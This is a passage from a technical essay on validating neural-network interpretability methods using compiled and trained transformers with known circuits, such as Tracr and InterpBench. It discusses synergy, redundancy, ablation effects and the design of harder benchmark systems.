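Compiled programs also lack backups, because the compiler builds each operation once. A method that scores components one at a time can therefore recover most of these circuits without having to handle redundant pairs or pairs that compute something jointly. The circuits do contain chains, which have a negative J, so compiled programs are a good place to check whether a search for synergy produces false positives.

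Tracr can turn an operation with two inputs into a lookup table over all pairs of values, so a programmer could write an exclusive-or or deliberately include a backup. But Tracr leaves out normalisation, which is one source of self-repair in language models.

### Training a transformer to follow a circuit

Most weights in a compiled transformer are zero, so it represents trained transformers poorly. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 86 small transformers trained to follow known circuits, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

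They started from interchange intervention training, which assigns each variable of the program to a component of the new transformer. The trainer picks two inputs, runs the program on the first, and gives one variable the value it would have on the second. Making the same swap in the transformer's assigned component has to produce the same output. For the fraction program, replacing is_x with its value from an input without any "x" must turn every answer into 0.

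This procedure never tests components that have no assigned variable. Suppose a transformer has to compute 3x + 2, and an assigned component does so correctly while two unassigned components add x and −x. These additions cancel, so the output is correct and every swap of the assigned component gives the right result, but swapping either unassigned component changes the output. Gupta and colleagues added a second penalty that applies when swapping an unassigned component changes the output. In the networks trained with this penalty, components outside the circuit had almost no effect when swapped one at a time, whereas some had large effects in networks trained without it.

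### Interaction in the trained networks

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in the compiled programs, not in the transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to imitate them. But the training procedure largely determines INT in those transformers too. INT is calculated from a clean run, a corrupted run, and a repeat of each with one component's activation taken from the other. Training pushes the transformer's answers to match the program's in all four runs, and requires that swapping the activation of a component outside the circuit change nothing. INT computed from the final answers should therefore be nearly the same as in the compiled program. INT computed from the logits could differ, because training does not fix the logits behind a right answer.

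The procedure constrains groups of components much less. For the 16 Tracr-based networks in the main evaluation, the trainer swapped one unassigned component at a time, so two that backed each other up would have passed. Gupta and colleagues also mean-ablated everything outside the circuit at once:

| Task | Largest single effect outside the circuit | Accuracy after ablating everything outside it |
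|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far | 0.09 | 0% |
| Share of opening minus closing tokens | 0.00 | 53% |
| Copying the input | 0.01 | 63% |
| Repeating each token in turn | 0.00 | 64% |
| Abbreviating each token | 0.00 | 74% |
| Classifying emojis | 0.00 | 100% |

Each single effect is the share of outputs that change. An effect that rounds to 0.00 is below 0.005, so the effects of more than 70 such components would have to add up to cause the 36-point loss on the repetition task. These transformers have at most four heads per layer, so they are unlikely to contain that many components.

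The excess may come from scoring answers as right or wrong, as in Ye's sorting networks, rather than from redundancy. In the fraction task, an answer counts as right only if it is within 0.05 of the original, and raising the tolerance to 0.25 raises the accuracy from 0% to 84%. Gupta and colleagues also point out that ablating many components at once can put a network into states it never normally reaches. Ablating the unused components in smaller groups and recording the change in the raw output would help distinguish these explanations.

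For 69 later networks, the trainer swapped a random half of the unassigned components together to discourage backups. This works well for small groups of duplicates, because a random half includes all k copies with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is one step in four for two copies but only about one in a thousand for ten. The training still swaps only one variable of the circuit at a time, so it does not determine J between two components inside the circuit.

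Whether a component counts as outside the circuit also depends on the replacement value. In the network for opening and closing tokens, swapping or mean-ablating any single outside component had almost no effect, but setting one of them to zero changed every output. Such a component can supply a constant that the rest of the network relies on, because the penalty applies only to changes between inputs.

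### Reaching the same behaviour by another route

Lindner and colleagues found that even light training can replace part of a mechanism. They compressed compiled networks by training a single matrix that maps the residual stream to fewer dimensions, keeping all other weights fixed. The training objective also rewarded matching the original output of every layer. The fraction program shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 without losing accuracy. A sorting program stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals. The compiled version used a separate dimension for each possible target position of a token, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. Lindner and colleagues concluded that the compiler's labels were no longer an exact ground truth for the compressed networks.

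Ordinary training allows many more explanations of the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive-or, and searched for every explanation that met the usual standards. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent readings, each assigning a logic gate to every unit. They also took two different algorithms for exclusive-or and searched the network for parts that behaved like each algorithm's steps when activations were swapped between inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 possible mappings in total.

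As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. Perhaps a network with less spare capacity has fewer ways to do each task. If so, this may limit the number of explanations for language models, since they do many tasks. But a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

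These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat, because many of the circuits overlap, and adding a harmless unit to a valid circuit can produce another valid one. They also concern explanations rather than ablation effects. Once an experimenter fixes the components, replacement values, inputs and score, c(A) has one value for every set A, and these values determine every role defined by c. Two analysts can agree that a pair has J = −3 and still disagree about which logic gates it implements. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network. It matters a great deal when a researcher trains a toy network on exclusive-or and then treats one textbook algorithm as the right answer.

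### What built systems can establish

When the role of each component is known, a method's errors can be counted. If the method misses a synergistic pair in even one built network, it does not always find synergy. Testing it on a set of such networks gives its rates of missed components and false alarms. Varying the number of interventions, as Erramilli did with 64 planted components, shows how much data it needs. If a method recovered the right circuit in all 86 InterpBench networks, and these were a random sample of their kind, its failure rate on that kind would be below about 3.4% with 95% confidence.

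Known circuits also make it easier to tell methods apart. Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 networks. A method that removes connections step by step clearly beat one that learns which whole components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier tests, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not shown which of the two was better. A simple gradient-based method did worst, but gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because training had continued until the scores were perfect. Part of the ranking may therefore reflect how the networks were made.

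A method under test can also rely on what the builder knows about the network. *Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, introduced in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), splits a network's weights into parts that sum to the original weights, each meant to be one mechanism. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, this method recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks only within a very narrow range of settings. One setting was the number of mechanisms active on each input, which an analyst of a language model would not usually know. The newer method does not need that setting and succeeded on all its toy networks. But it finds small pieces that someone still has to group into mechanisms. The researchers already knew the right groups, so these tests did not test the grouping.

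### What the builder has already decided

No built system can reveal how common each role is in trained networks, because the builder chooses the number. That choice also affects how good a method looks. Suppose a method detects 90% of synergistic pairs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

| Share of pairs that are synergistic | Share of flagged pairs that are synergistic |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
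| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% |

Tomaszewski's network, with 3 synergistic pairs among 276, is close to the middle row, but a language model may not be.

The builder of a network also controls how sharply circuit components differ from the others in their effect on the output. In 11 of the 16 main InterpBench networks, swapping any single circuit component changed the output every time. When Gupta and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 small, swapping a component of the IOI circuit changed the output 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for components outside it. Some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it. They left out the first MLP block, which has a very large effect but no agreed label. A method that works when effects are near 0 or 1 may have no sensible threshold for GPT-2 small.

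The units of analysis in a compiled network are correct by construction, but in a trained network they may cut across the real mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found that the pieces of its attention layers typically spanned several heads. Two heads that share one critical mechanism may therefore each look redundant, just as one critical layer can contain two redundant heads. Erramilli therefore treats the choice of units as the experimenter's hypothesis. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* adds that one must first accept that true mechanisms exist at all in a non-toy network.

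A role label may also mean more than the test behind it measures. When a builder wires two components into an AND gate and labels them synergistic, the label describes the wiring. A method that only checks for a negative J will find the pair and score perfectly. In a trained network, the same method will also flag chains, which the perfect score gives no reason to expect. The score is evidence only that the method detects a negative J, not that it detects cooperation.

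### Simple systems as a first hurdle

Gupta and colleagues defend InterpBench as a worst-case analysis, arguing that a method that can't find the right circuit in such small networks will not give faithful results in the largest language models. Lindner and colleagues similarly recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

Failures on networks with known answers are useful because it is much easier to discover a method's flaw there than to argue about it in GPT-2. But a method that fails on a simple system does not always fail on a real one. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that some methods might depend on features of real networks that compiled ones lack. The small gradients in InterpBench are one possible case, and Tomaszewski's isolated synergistic pairs are another, since interactions in trained networks may be easier to predict. It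 is therefore worth finding out why a method failed before discarding it.

The defence is weaker when a method succeeds, because a test is useful only if it contains the difficulty in question. Most Tracr programs contain no redundancy or joint computation, so success on them is no evidence that a method can identify either. Tomaszewski's network is a better test for those roles, although it is much less like a language model.

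### A harder test system

A more demanding system could have 144 components, the same number as GPT-2 small has attention heads, and a score made of parts like these. Each letter stands for a component and equals 1 while that component works and 0 after ablation.

| Part of the score | Result of ablation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| a(x + y) − λxy | each single effect is a − λ, and J = λ | graded roles |
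| 2·max(x, y) + 3xz | x has an effect of 3, with J(x,y) = +2 and J(x,z) = −3 | overlapping groups |
| 3xyz | every single, pair and triple effect is 3 | third-order synergy |
| 3(xy + yz + xz) − 3(x + y + z) | single and pair effects are 3, but the triple effect is 0 | false third-order synergy |

In the first row, with a = 2, raising λ from 0 to 2 gradually turns two independent components into perfect backups. Setting a = 0 and λ = −3 gives the pair S1 and S2 from the seven-part network. In the second row, x looks critical when ablated alone, although it has a backup for one job and needs a partner for the other. The results in the last two rows differ only when all three components are ablated together, so a method limited to pairs cannot distinguish them.

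The system should also include chains with the same J as the synergistic pairs, so that a method gets credit for synergy only if it can distinguish the pairs from the chains. Since the base rate of interacting pairs is unknown, the builder could make versions in which 0.1%, 1% and 10% of pairs interact, and report the share of false alarms for each. Some versions should spread a mechanism over several heads to show how a method behaves when it uses the wrong units.

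A trained version could use InterpBench's procedure, but the trainer would have to swap groups of components both inside and outside the circuit. Training might still change the components' roles, so the builder should measure the single, pair and planted triple effects again afterward and grade methods against both those measurements and the original design.
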